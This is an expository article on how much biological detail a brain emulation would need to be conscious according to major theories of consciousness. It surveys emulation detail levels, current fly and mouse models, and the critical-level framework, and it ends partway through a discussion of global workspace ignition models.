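# How Much Detail a Brain Emulation Needs to Be Conscious, According to the Major Theories of Consciousness

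## What is a brain emulation, and how much detail can it contain?

A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a brain's components and their interactions at a chosen level of detail. The best-known form is whole brain emulation, popularly called "mind uploading", which would involve scanning a particular brain, reconstructing its structure in software and running the result. Neuroscientists want such models to test treatments for brain disease and theories of perception and memory. The models also raise the philosophical questions of whether an emulation would have experiences and how closely it would have to copy a brain to have them.

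Much of the field's vocabulary comes from a 2007 workshop in Oxford and the roadmap that followed it, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). Emulation was then purely theoretical. As of late 2026, researchers have run the wiring of an entire fly brain as a network of simulated neurons, and supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. All of these models leave out most of the biology. Whether the missing biology matters for consciousness depends on what consciousness is, and there is no agreement on that.

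### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those results. In their formal version, x is the state of a brain, I is its input, and f is the rule that carries the state from one moment to the next, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A model that gives the same outputs for the same inputs is a simulation, whatever its internal rule. It is an emulation only if that rule is f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. No brain model could meet this standard exactly, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so Sandberg and Bostrom allow the emulation to diverge from the original, but only as far as the original might itself have diverged under the same noise.

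*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none. The diary contains too little information to reconstruct the writer's brain. For the same reason, lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model has the right internal processes, and most theories of consciousness are about those processes.

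How much of the inside must a model get right before it deserves the name? On the website of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum standard with five conditions:

- The model covers nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- Its connections follow an accurate connectome, meaning a wiring diagram at the level of single synapses.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, each with a single voltage and no spatial structure.
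- It runs on the timescale of spikes, the millisecond-long electrical pulses with which most neurons signal.

The standard's website defines "whole brain" as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full text uses 90% of neurons. A model that meets the standard is a candidate emulation, and how accurately it matches the living brain is measured separately. The standard is a convention for modelling brain function and explicitly excludes consciousness, so falling below it does not show that a model lacks experience.

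### The ladder of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the possible detail into eleven levels, adapting a scale that the neuroscientist John Fiala proposed at the workshop. From level 4 onward, each level adds something to the one before it.

| Level | Type of model | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational modules | Information and the steps that process it, as in classic AI | All anatomy |
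| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Functional areas and the connections typical of the species | Everything inside an area; individual differences in wiring |
| 3 | Population network | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections | Single spikes and their timing |
| 4 | Spiking network | Spikes, firing properties, changing synapses | The neuron's shape and its ion channels |
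| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | Most of the cell's chemistry |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | Proteins and gene activity |
| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, levels of gene expression | How proteins join into complexes |
| 8 | Protein complexes | The states of those complexes | Where in the cell they sit |
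| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Their locations and the cell's internal geometry | Single molecules |
| 10 | Single molecules | Positions and random motion of molecules | Quantum effects |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Nothing at the molecular scale |

Regional models, also called neural-mass models, combine the map of areas from level 2 with the averaged activity from level 3. They represent each brain region with a few variables and do not include individual neurons.

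Emulating a brain at the least detailed levels takes little computing power but a great deal of understanding, since the modeller has to know what a brain area computes before writing it as a module. At the most detailed levels, the physics is familiar, but the amount of data and computation required is absurdly large. The hope behind emulation is that a level in between will work. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that the large, slow behaviour of a system does not depend on the particulars of its small, fast parts. Digital computers have this property, so one can emulate an old machine bit by bit without modelling the currents in its circuits, but turbulent fluids do not. If the brain lacks it too, no intermediate level will work.

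An informal poll at the workshop favoured levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. These were a small group's opinions about reproducing brain function. Sandberg and Bostrom defined a "mind emulation" as one with the same kind of subjective states as the original brain, but declined to examine what it would require.

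### Spikes and rates

The step between levels 3 and 4 matters a great deal for theories of consciousness, and two short equations show what it involves.

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is the standard point neuron of level 4. Its voltage obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + g

Here V is the voltage across the cell's membrane and t is time. V leaks back to the resting voltage E when no input arrives, and the time constant τ sets how quickly. The term g is the summed input from other neurons, in millivolts. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike, V drops to a reset value, and the neuron ignores input for a brief refractory period.

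The fly-brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 has a resting voltage of −52 mV, a threshold of −45 mV and a τ of 20 ms. Each arriving spike raises g by 0.275 mV for every synapse it crosses, and g then decays with a time constant of 5 ms. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (Asis, 2026) lists and reuses these settings. Suppose that neurons A and B each make 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron C. A spike from A raises g by 27.5 mV, but g decays faster than V can follow, so V rises only about 4.3 mV, less than the 7 mV C needs to fire. If A and B fire together, their combined effect would raise V by 8.7 mV, so C fires roughly 4 ms after the spikes arrive. If B fires 20 ms after A, C receives the same two spikes but doesn't fire, because only part of A's effect remains to add to B's and V peaks about 6.5 mV above rest.

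A population-rate equation describes a whole group of neurons with one number:

T dr/dt = −r + F(wr + I)

Here r is the group's average firing rate, T is the time constant with which the rate adjusts, w is how strongly the group excites itself, I is the input from elsewhere, and F converts the total input into a firing rate. In the simplest case, F leaves a positive total unchanged and returns zero otherwise. If T is 10 ms, w is 0.5 and I is worth 10 spikes per second, the firing rate of a silent group climbs towards 20 spikes per second, where r = 0.5r + 10, and reaches 12.6 after 20 ms. The final rate is twice what it would be if the group did not excite itself. A regional model links many such equations, with a separate w for every connection between regions.

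The second equation doesn't represent whether the neurons fire in unison or at scattered moments, so r can't capture the 20 ms delay that silenced neuron C. A rate model can still control behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one, based on recordings from larval zebrafish, that used vision alone to keep both a simulated fish and a physical robot in place against moving water.

Multicompartment neurons are at level 5, below the point neuron. A real neuron has branching dendrites that collect input and a cell body that sums it. The modeller divides the neuron into connected compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and current flows between neighbouring compartments. An input far out on a branch then reaches the cell body later and weaker than one close to the cell body, and two inputs on the same branch can affect each other before either arrives. If the modeller also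 puts voltage-sensitive channels on the branches, the dendrites become active and can generate their own pulses. Some theories of consciousness treat this ability as essential.

### What exists now

Brain emulation has begun with small animals, because their wiring is known. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes an integrated model of the nematode *C. elegans*, its body and its environment that represents 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Models of the fruit fly are much further along. Shiu's model simulates the adult fly brain at level 4, with 127,400 integrate-and-fire neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) fits the fly's connectome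 onto twelve brain-inspired chips.

Two fly models from autumn 2026 go further than Shiu's, which could not learn because its synapses never changed. Asis modelled 139,248 neurons and let one class of synapse change, consisting of 18,674 connections in the fly's olfactory memory centre. After 30 pairings of an odour with simulated punishment, the response to that odour in the output neurons that promote approach fell from 11.3 to 0.3 spikes per second. Their response to an unpaired odour fell only a little. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) added the nerve cord, for a total of 172,433 neurons, and connected the network to a simulated body without training it. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of cluttered arenas. It reached 18% when the wiring was shuffled so that each neuron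 kept its number of connections but not its partners.

That control matters because behaviour alone is weak evidence that the wiring contributes anything. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of a brain model steering a virtual body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the system "still very much a work-in-progress", and critics in *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asked how the brain could control the body without a modelled nerve cord. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington trained a network with a worm's connectome to drive a fly's body, as The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models* reports. With enough training, then, a network can move a fly's legs even if its wiring comes from another animal. Minnick and colleagues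 did no training, so their shuffled control is better evidence that the fly's wiring contributes something, although they still used a fixed rule of their own to turn the motor neurons' output into steps.

The fly models also show what a wiring diagram leaves out. Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways with known roles, and seven met the criteria they had set in advance. The escape-jump pathway failed at its last connection, where a living fly has an electrical junction as well as chemical synapses, and worked once they added a substitute for that junction. An odour activated 68% of the cells that encode odours, against 5 to 10% in a real fly, until they cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength. To fix problems in the same part of the brain, Asis had to reverse the sign of 44 neurons and multiply another set of connections by eight. A complete connectome with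 identical point neurons therefore seems close to a working fly brain in some circuits but far from one in others. These models meet the minimum standard for neuron count, wiring and timescale, but they represent cell types in little detail, because every neuron has the same electrical properties and differs only in its connections and in whether it excites or inhibits.

So far, no simulation of a mammal's brain has been both detailed and complete. The most detailed large model is a simulation of the mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, from November 2025. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the project's site, Neulite. The cortex holds about 10 million of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a research institute in Seattle, told GeekWire that each neuron in the model has hundreds of compartments and that the simulation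 ran 32 times slower than real time. This is level 5, with a qualification. The neurons are of a type documented in the Allen Institute's *Biophysical Models*. They keep their full three-dimensional shape, but all ten of their active ion conductances are at the cell body, so the dendrites only pass current along. Arkhipov also said the simulation still lacks plasticity, neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond) and detailed sensory input, among other things.

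Simulations now include as many neurons as a human brain, but they do not reproduce any real brain's wiring. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion point neurons at 1/120 of real speed, for about five minutes of biological time. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that the team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) have since simulated a network with 100 trillion synapses on 11.2 million processor cores. They used MRI data to set the probability of a connection between two small volumes of brain, then generated the individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence on plasticity to set its parameters across a whole brain. Such a network is at level 4, but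 it fails the minimum standard on wiring because it does not copy any person's connectome.

No model has yet reproduced any animal's full range of behaviour, its learning over days and years, or an individual's memories. Schons lists four things an emulation needs (a wiring diagram, non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems, accurate neural activity, and plasticity) and finds that no existing model has them all. Models are also hard to check because nobody has recorded every neuron in any brain at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades.

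### Consciousness and the theories

The word "consciousness" has at least two meanings. *Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience, such as tasting coffee or having a headache. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. *Conscious access* is the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. A driver who can say that the light is red has access to that fact. Experiments mostly measure access, because they depend on what people report. The theories disagree about whether there can be experience without access.

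*Computational functionalism* is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever hardware performs them. If it is true, the detail an emulation needs depends on which computations are the right ones. If it is false, a program may not be conscious however detailed it is.

A being has *moral status* if its interests matter for their own sake. Many philosophers hold that the capacity for experience, or at least for suffering, is enough to give a being moral status. On that view, choosing one level of detail over another could determine whether the people running an emulation are responsible for its welfare.

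Theories of consciousness emphasise different features of the brain, so they differ on how coarse a description can be and still include what consciousness depends on. The coarsest such description can be called a theory's critical level. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Recurrent processing theory attributes experience to feedback loops, chiefly within the sensory areas. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Attention schema theory attributes people's belief that they are aware to the brain's simplified model of its own attention. Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness, as people ordinarily conceive of it, only seems to exist. According to predictive processing, the brain predicts its own sensory input and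 corrects its errors, and some versions identify experience with those predictions. Synchrony theories emphasise neurons that fire in step, while the dynamic core hypothesis emphasises a shifting cluster of neurons that interact more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain. Dendritic theories focus on processes inside single cells, in which certain cortical neurons combine input to their outer branches with input near the cell body. Embodied and biological theories base experience on the regulation of a living body. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the causal structure of the physical system itself, which would rule out a conscious emulation on an ordinary computer at any level of detail.

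## How does a theory of consciousness imply a level of detail?

Most theories of consciousness are theories of the human brain, and few of their proponents have said how closely a computer model would have to copy it. The answer depends on each theory's critical level, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for finding that level. The paper is mainly about AI systems such as language models, but its method works for anything that can be described at more than one scale, including a brain emulation.

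### Coarse-graining and the critical level

To coarse-grain a system is to describe it at a lower resolution, treating states as the same if they differ only in ways we choose to ignore. For example, describing a gas by its temperature and pressure groups together an enormous number of arrangements of its molecules. Mathematically, a coarse-graining is a many-to-one function g from fine states to a smaller set of coarse ones, so g(s) = g(s′) for many different states s and s′. The population-rate equation in the previous section relies on such a function, since r is how often a group of neurons fires, regardless of whether they fire in unison.

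A description is detailed enough for a given theory if two systems that share it can't differ in consciousness. Many descriptions pass this test, because adding irrelevant detail to an adequate description leaves it adequate. The critical level is the coarsest one that passes. At a coarser level, a conscious system and an unconscious one could have the same description. For example, a description of how often groups of neurons fire would be enough if consciousness depended only on those rates, but too coarse if it depended on the neurons firing in unison.

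Three small machines show how systems can match at one level and differ at the next. Each takes a number I and returns another number.

- The loop is a single unit that feeds its output back into itself. Its value starts at 0, and at each of four steps it halves the value and adds I.
- The chain is a row of four units. Each halves the number it receives from the unit before it (the first starts from 0), adds I and passes the result on.
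- The multiplier is a single unit that multiplies I by 1.875.

If I is 10, the loop's value goes through 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The four units of the chain produce the same four numbers, and the multiplier gives 18.75 at once. The three machines also give the same output as each other for every other input, so a description of inputs and outputs can't distinguish them. A description of the steps distinguishes the multiplier from the other two, but not the loop from the chain, because those two carry out the same operations in the same order. Telling them apart requires a description of which parts act on which. The loop's unit acts on its own later state, whereas influence in the chain runs only one way.

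Chandaria and colleagues make the same comparison with neural networks. The brain's visual areas exchange signals in loops, but a deep enough one-way network could in principle carry out the same processing. If recurrent processing theory requires only that processing, the two networks are equally good candidates for consciousness, but if it requires physical parts that constrain one another, only the network with loops qualifies. One could object that the networks don't run the same algorithm, since the one-way network needs another unit for every extra step and the loop can run indefinitely. The boundary between the two levels therefore depends partly on what counts as the same algorithm.

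### Five levels of description

Chandaria and colleagues sort the theories into five levels of detail, from coarsest to finest. They count a level as separate only if a serious theory places consciousness there and appeals to something that can't be described at the next coarser level.

| Level | What the description keeps | Theories placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Inputs and outputs | Analytic behaviourism |
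| Computational | The steps that turn inputs into outputs | Global workspace, higher-order, recurrent processing, attention schema and predictive processing theories |
| Causal structure | How the system's physical parts constrain one another | Integrated information theory; physical readings of recurrent processing, global workspace and predictive processing theories |
| Organismic | Self-maintenance, regulation of the body, feelings of good and bad | John Searle's biological naturalism, Anil Seth's beast machine theory, biopsychism |
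| Organism and environment | The ongoing interaction between a body and its surroundings | Enactivism, sensorimotor contingency theory, ecological psychology, the extended mind thesis |

Analytic behaviourists hold that to be conscious is to behave in certain ways. The theories in the bottom two rows belong to the embodied and biological family from the previous section. Three theories appear twice because the same neuroscience supports both a claim about processing and a claim about physical causes. Other theories require a particular material or physical process, such as carbon chemistry or electromagnetic fields. Chandaria and colleagues treat these requirements as restrictions on what may fill a role at one of the five levels, rather than as a separate level.

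This hierarchy differs from Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder, which ranks models by the smallest component they represent. A spiking network and a model of single molecules are far apart on the ladder, but on an ordinary computer both are programs. The extra detail changes which computation the machine performs, but it doesn't make the machine's chips constrain one another as neurons do or give the machine a metabolism. So according to theories at the three finer levels, modeling the brain in more detail may not help make an emulation conscious.

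For theories at the computational level, adding detail may help a great deal, but the hierarchy doesn't show how much is needed. The averaged activity of brain regions and the exchange of spikes between neurons are both computations, but they differ in detail. Chandaria and colleagues acknowledge this as the "specificity problem". Even after picking a level, a theorist must decide how precisely to state the conditions at that level. For example, a workspace theorist must decide whether a workspace needs a limited capacity, as the human one has. The five theories in the computational row could therefore require quite different emulations.

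Chandaria and colleagues also admit that a single critical level is an idealisation. A theory may have requirements at several levels, so they define its critical level as the finest that any of its requirements needs. The levels also differ in more than resolution, since some steps up the hierarchy leave out part of the world, such as the environment, instead of making the description coarser. And some theories concern the relations between scales. Borjan Milinković and Jaan Aru, for instance, propose that biological computation is "scale-inseparable", meaning that molecules, cells and populations of neurons shape one another so closely that no scale can be treated alone. If consciousness depended on that, every coarse description would lose something essential. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that Milinković and Aru have not yet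 shown this feature to be part of consciousness rather than just a fact about how brains produce it.

### Constitutive and supporting detail

An emulation may need a fine-grained model even if the theory's critical level is coarse. It has to produce the right coarse pattern from moment to moment, and details that aren't part of the theory may determine that pattern.

Suppose that, according to some theory, consciousness depends only on how often each neuron fires. A model that tracks only firing rates may still get those rates wrong. In the previous section's example, neuron C fired only if the spikes from A and B came close together. A and B fire once each whether or not C fires, so their rates don't determine C's. *Software in the natural world* (2024) calls a set of coarse variables causally closed if setting them is enough to determine the coarse outcomes, a property closely related to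 Sandberg and Bostrom's scale separation. The firing rates in this example are not causally closed. When closure fails, the modeller has to include some of the finer detail or find a substitute for it.

Detail is constitutive if a theory makes it part of what consciousness is. It is supporting if it isn't part of the theory but a model needs it to reproduce what the theory requires. Chandaria and colleagues similarly distinguish theories on which a biological mechanism is part of consciousness from theories on which it just happens to be the only mechanism that can do the necessary job. A model can use a substitute for supporting detail. For example, when a substitute for an electrical junction repaired the fly model's escape-jump pathway, it only had to have the right effect on the next neuron. If electrical junctions were constitutive of some experience, a numerical substitute might not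 be enough to produce it.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), argues that copying a person's connectome would probably not copy their psychology. A connectome leaves out many things that affect how a brain works, including serotonin, dopamine and other neuromodulators, hormones from the adrenal glands and sex organs, the brain's non-neuronal cells (glia), and even the electrical connections between neurons. In the worm *C. elegans*, neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse, and in nervous systems generally they can turn steady firing into bursts or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can quickly make people sleepy, calm or excited, or make them hallucinate, probably without changing the connectome.

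Mandelbaum concludes that there are two options. One is that the brain's particular biology is essential to consciousness, so functionalism about experience is false. The other is "subneural functionalism", the view that the functions that matter are below the level of the neuron, perhaps as far down as biochemistry. Subneural functionalism allows a conscious emulation in principle. Emulation was appealing because one could copy a brain's parts without understanding the whole, but the further down the relevant functions are, the more data and understanding the copy would need. Mandelbaum thinks an emulation that had to match the brain molecule for molecule would be unworkable for the foreseeable future.

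The argument is convincing against the idea that wiring is enough, but weaker as a case for modeling detail far below the neuron. A drug that causes hallucinations presumably does so by changing how neurons fire, and a model might capture that change with a few adjustable numbers for each neuron and synapse, without representing any molecules. Whether a few numbers would be enough is an empirical question. Mandelbaum also regards global workspace and higher-order theories as favorable to emulation, because they define consciousness by function and treat neural machinery as the way humans happen to carry out that function. On those theories, neuromodulators are at most supporting detail. They might be constitutive on the biological theory associated with the philosopher Ned Block, which ties experience to the brain's conversion of signals between electrical and chemical form.

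*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes to settle such questions by testing. It defines fidelity as how well an emulation matches the original on a large battery of tests. Some tests would compare the activity of the two networks, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes, synchrony and responses to stimulation. Others would compare the emulation's behaviour with the person's on mazes, memory tasks and questions about the person's past. The emulation should match the person rather than score as high as possible, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

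A modeller could then remove detail until the tests fail, although there may be no sharp point at which they do. Linssen and Koene note that when researchers simplify a multicompartment neuron, the error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and there is no established rule for how many are enough. The simulation's settings matter too. If its time steps are too long, the neurons can fire in a synchrony that the real network doesn't have. That might be tolerable if consciousness depended on average firing rates, but it would be a serious error if consciousness depended on synchrony. A theory of consciousness therefore helps to determine which tests an emulation has to pass.

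Linssen and Koene say a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient for judging an emulation's fidelity. They assume that emulation will work and leave the debate about consciousness to others. Their tests can expose missing supporting detail, because a model without it functions differently. If constitutive detail were missing but the model functioned just as well without it, the tests would not detect the omission.

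### The storm and the calculator

Searle argued in 1980 that a program could not produce a mind, however closely it followed the brain. He saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything than to expect a simulated storm to make anything wet. One of his examples was a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system gives correct answers to questions in Chinese, but Searle thought it absurd that the man, the pipes or the two together would understand the language. In his view, the system copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not the brain's causal powers, by which he meant its ability to produce mental states. He accepted that an artificial machine might have such powers, but denied that it could have them just by running a program.

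The standard reply is that some simulations are the real thing. Chandaria and colleagues give the example of software that simulates a desktop calculator. When someone types in 2 + 2 and the software returns 4, it has actually done the sum. Digital currency is likewise real currency, though a digital tikka masala is not a real one. A simulation preserves a system's abstract relations but not its material. Simulated addition is therefore real addition, because addition consists of such relations, but a simulated storm lacks the moving air and water that make up a real one.

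Both sides are right about their own examples, but neither shows which example consciousness resembles. Searle's analogy works only if the critical level for consciousness is physical, as it is for a storm, and the calculator reply works only if that level is computational. Each side therefore assumes its own answer about the critical level, and Chandaria and colleagues conclude that the argument settles nothing. The water-pipe example relies on the intuition that pipes can't understand, but people who think computation is enough may not share it. Intuitions about a man turning valves may also be a poor guide to a system with hundreds of trillions of connections.

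A defender of conscious machines could also take an intermediate position, agreeing with Searle that computation alone is not enough for consciousness but holding that the right computation together with suitable sensors, effectors and hardware would be. Computers are physical objects with properties besides their programs. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, points out that a computer model of an oven cannot cook a turkey, but a computer that emits microwaves could.

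The dispute affects how much extra detail could achieve. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, however detailed the simulation. If Searle is right, simulating proteins as well as spiking neurons likewise brings a program no closer to consciousness. If the reply is right, extra detail helps only until the program performs the relevant computation. For this reason, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, separates the question of what explains brain function from the question of what makes an emulation conscious. Nobody knows whether neurons and synapses are enough to explain how the brain functions. Even if some finite list of features explained all human behaviour, it would not follow that an emulation with those features was conscious unless functionalism were true.

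### Necessary conditions, sufficient conditions and indicators

What a theory implies about detail also depends on whether it states a sufficient condition for consciousness, a necessary condition or only an indicator. A sufficient condition sets an upper limit on the detail required. If broadcasting information to many specialised systems is sufficient, then any model that does so is conscious, however crude it is otherwise. A necessary condition sets a lower limit. If consciousness requires a metabolism, a model without one is not conscious, but a model with one might still lack something else that is needed. An indicator raises the probability of consciousness to the extent that conscious systems are more likely to have it than unconscious ones, so an emulation could have several indicators without being conscious, or lack several and still be conscious.

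Chandaria and colleagues read computational functionalism and integrated information theory as stating sufficient conditions for consciousness, and biological naturalism as stating a necessary one. They regard global workspace theory, on many readings, as mainly a description of how consciousness works in people, and so as a source of indicators. They list indicators such as feedback loops and a model of the self, and use them as evidence in a Bayesian model. Such a list is not enough to establish a critical level in the strict sense, because a description that captures every indicator may still omit something consciousness depends on.

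Most theories don't yet state a sufficient condition for consciousness that we could apply to any system. Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, call a theory universal if it can be used to determine whether any dynamical system is conscious, given a full description of the system at the theory's own level of detail or finer. They judge that global workspace and higher-order theories fall short because their central terms have no mathematical definition. Higher-order theories, for example, require a metarepresentation. If that is simply some function of another representation, every layer of an ordinary neural network is a metarepresentation of the layer before it, so the requirement excludes almost nothing. Kanai and Fujisawa think better definitions could make these theories universal, and cite integrated information theory as one that already is.

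Even with better definitions, the evidence would be limited, because scientists have tested these theories only on humans and a few other vertebrates, chiefly monkeys. Schwitzgebel calls this the problem of the narrow evidence base. He argues that even if global broadcasting and consciousness always occurred together in vertebrates, that would not show that they always occur together in every possible system.

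A coarse emulation also faces this problem. Although it copies the brain that scientists have studied, it leaves out things that their experiments held fixed. When researchers compare brain activity for an image that people report seeing with activity for one that they miss, the participants have dendrites, glia and a metabolism in both cases. The comparison can show what changes in a human brain when an image becomes conscious, but not whether the same change would be enough for consciousness in a system without those things.

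## How much detail does global workspace theory require?

Global workspace theory ties consciousness to broadcasting information, so a model might meet its requirements while leaving out most of the biology. Simulations partly support this, since even models that average the activity within each brain region reproduce the sudden, widespread activity that the theory's proponents associate with conscious access. It is less clear that these models have much information to broadcast, or any specialised systems to receive it.

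### From Baars's workspace to neurons

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988, and Chateau-Laurent (2020) explains it clearly in *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*. Most mental work happens in specialised processors, which run in parallel and without consciousness. One might recognise faces, for example, while another works out the meaning of a sentence. A processor's results stay inside it unless they enter the global workspace, a shared space that every processor can read but that holds very little at a time. Processors compete to put their information there, sometimes by forming coalitions, and the winning information goes to all the other processors.

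Suppose a kettle starts to whistle. If the sound wins the competition, the language system can name it, memory can store it and the motor system can send the hearer to the kitchen. Otherwise, the auditory system still analyses the sound, but no other system can use the result.

*Experimental and Theoretical Approaches to Conscious Processing* (Dehaene and Changeux, 2011) describes evidence for this division of labour. People can see a word flashed for 33 milliseconds on its own, but not if it is masked by meaningless shapes shown immediately before and after it. Masked stimuli still affect behaviour, but within limits. For example, people can apply one arithmetic operation to a number they haven't consciously seen, but not two in a row. The theory predicts this if a single processor can carry out one step alone but needs the workspace to send its result to another processor.

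In Dehaene and Changeux's version of the theory, the workspace is a network of neurons with long axons that connect distant parts of the cortex, and these neurons are especially common in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas. Words masked so that people don't see them still activate the part of the visual cortex that recognises words, but visible words activate it much more strongly, and the activity then spreads to those three areas. Scalp recordings show that the first 200 milliseconds of processing can be the same whether or not someone sees the stimulus. The most consistent difference is a broad wave of activity 300 to 500 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. Dehaene and Changeux call this activity ignition and regard it as the neural form of conscious access. The Cogitate experiment, a large test of rival theories, did not find all the ignition that the theory predicted.

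### How ignition works

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, simulated the whole process in a small network. The network has four levels, from A at the bottom, which receives the stimulus through the thalamus, to D at the top. Each level has two groups of cells, one for each of two possible stimuli.

When a stimulus arrives, a pulse of firing travels up from level A to level D. If the stimulus is very brief, the pulse dies away. If it lasts longer, the upper levels become active enough to send excitation back down to the cells that excited them. Level A then fires in two bursts, the first driven by the stimulus and the second by feedback. Once started, this loop sustains itself for 200 to 300 milliseconds, however short the stimulus was, while inhibition silences the cells for the other stimulus. The loop stops because each spike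 adds to a current that makes the next spike harder to produce. When Dehaene and Changeux removed the feedback connections, only the first burst remained.

How long a stimulus must last to cause ignition depends on how alert the network is. The model represents alertness with a single adjustable current instead of simulating acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin and the other chemicals that wake the cortex. When the current is high, a 5-millisecond stimulus can ignite the network. At a lower setting the stimulus must last 15 milliseconds, and at a still lower one more than 30. If the current is reduced further, no stimulus ignites the network, however long or strong. A few numbers can therefore reproduce some of the effects of neuromodulators, at least in a model this simple.

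Near the threshold, the outcome is all or nothing. Dehaene and Changeux presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times. The first burst appeared on most trials, but the second was either absent or strong, with few cases in between. Activity in the two kinds of trial was similar until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, then diverged sharply. Ignition was more likely if the stimulus arrived when the background rhythm had brought the cells closer to firing.

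The population-rate equation from the first section shows why there is no stable halfway state. Take one group of neurons that obeys

T dr/dt = −r + F(wr + I)

with T = 60 ms and w = 1. This time let F be a switch that returns 40 spikes per second if its total input is above 20, and zero otherwise. Without a stimulus, I is 0 and the group has two stable states. It can stay silent, or it can fire at 40 indefinitely, because its own output then keeps the switch on. A rate below 20 falls back to zero and a rate above 20 climbs to 40.

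A stimulus worth 25 keeps the switch on whatever the group is doing, so the silent state is no longer stable and the rate starts to climb towards 40. This is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of a system's states. A slightly longer stimulus can now make a large and lasting difference. If the stimulus ends after 30 ms, the rate has reached 15.7 and the group falls silent again. If it ends after 50 ms, the rate has reached 22.6, and it continues to climb to 40 and stays there.

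### Ignition in networks of spiking neurons

Dehaene and Changeux's 2005 network is at level 4 of Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder. Its building block is a column of 120 point neurons (80 excitatory and 40 inhibitory) that represents a small patch of cortex and the part of the thalamus connected to it. The network has two columns at each of its own four levels, for a total of about 960 neurons.

The most informative test for emulation was a change of cell type. In one version of the model, every neuron had two extra ion currents that made its voltage oscillate 30 to 45 times per second even in isolation. In another, Dehaene and Changeux removed both currents, leaving integrate-and-fire cells with a randomly varying threshold. In isolation, the voltage of these cells did not oscillate below the firing threshold. But a column of 120 of them produced a similar rhythm, because a signal takes about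 25 milliseconds to go around the loop between thalamus and cortex, so it completes about 40 loops per second. The choice of cell made little difference to ignition in the full network, so the delays in the wiring could replace the ion currents. Both kinds of cell had only one compartment, however, so the comparison does not show whether dendrites matter.

A more recent network has to use the information it holds. In *Recovery from disorders of consciousness*, Achilli, Cautru and colleagues (2026) investigated why zolpidem, a sleeping pill, temporarily improves the condition of a few patients with severe brain injuries. Their main network has 149 spiking neurons: four for input, 144 in a workspace of four columns, and one for motor output. It receives a digit from 0 to 3 as input for 150 milliseconds. After another 150 to 250 milliseconds with no stimulus, it must respond if the digit was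 even. Its connections change with experience, and it learns the task within a few seconds of simulated time. Versions with up to 1,080 neurons also remained stable.

Achilli and colleagues then silenced some of the neurons, either in one cluster or scattered across the workspace, and gave the network ten seconds to recover. The table shows average scores over ten runs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Neurons silenced | Clustered damage | Scattered damage |
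|---|---|---|
| 3 of 116 excitatory | 0.93 | 0.97 |
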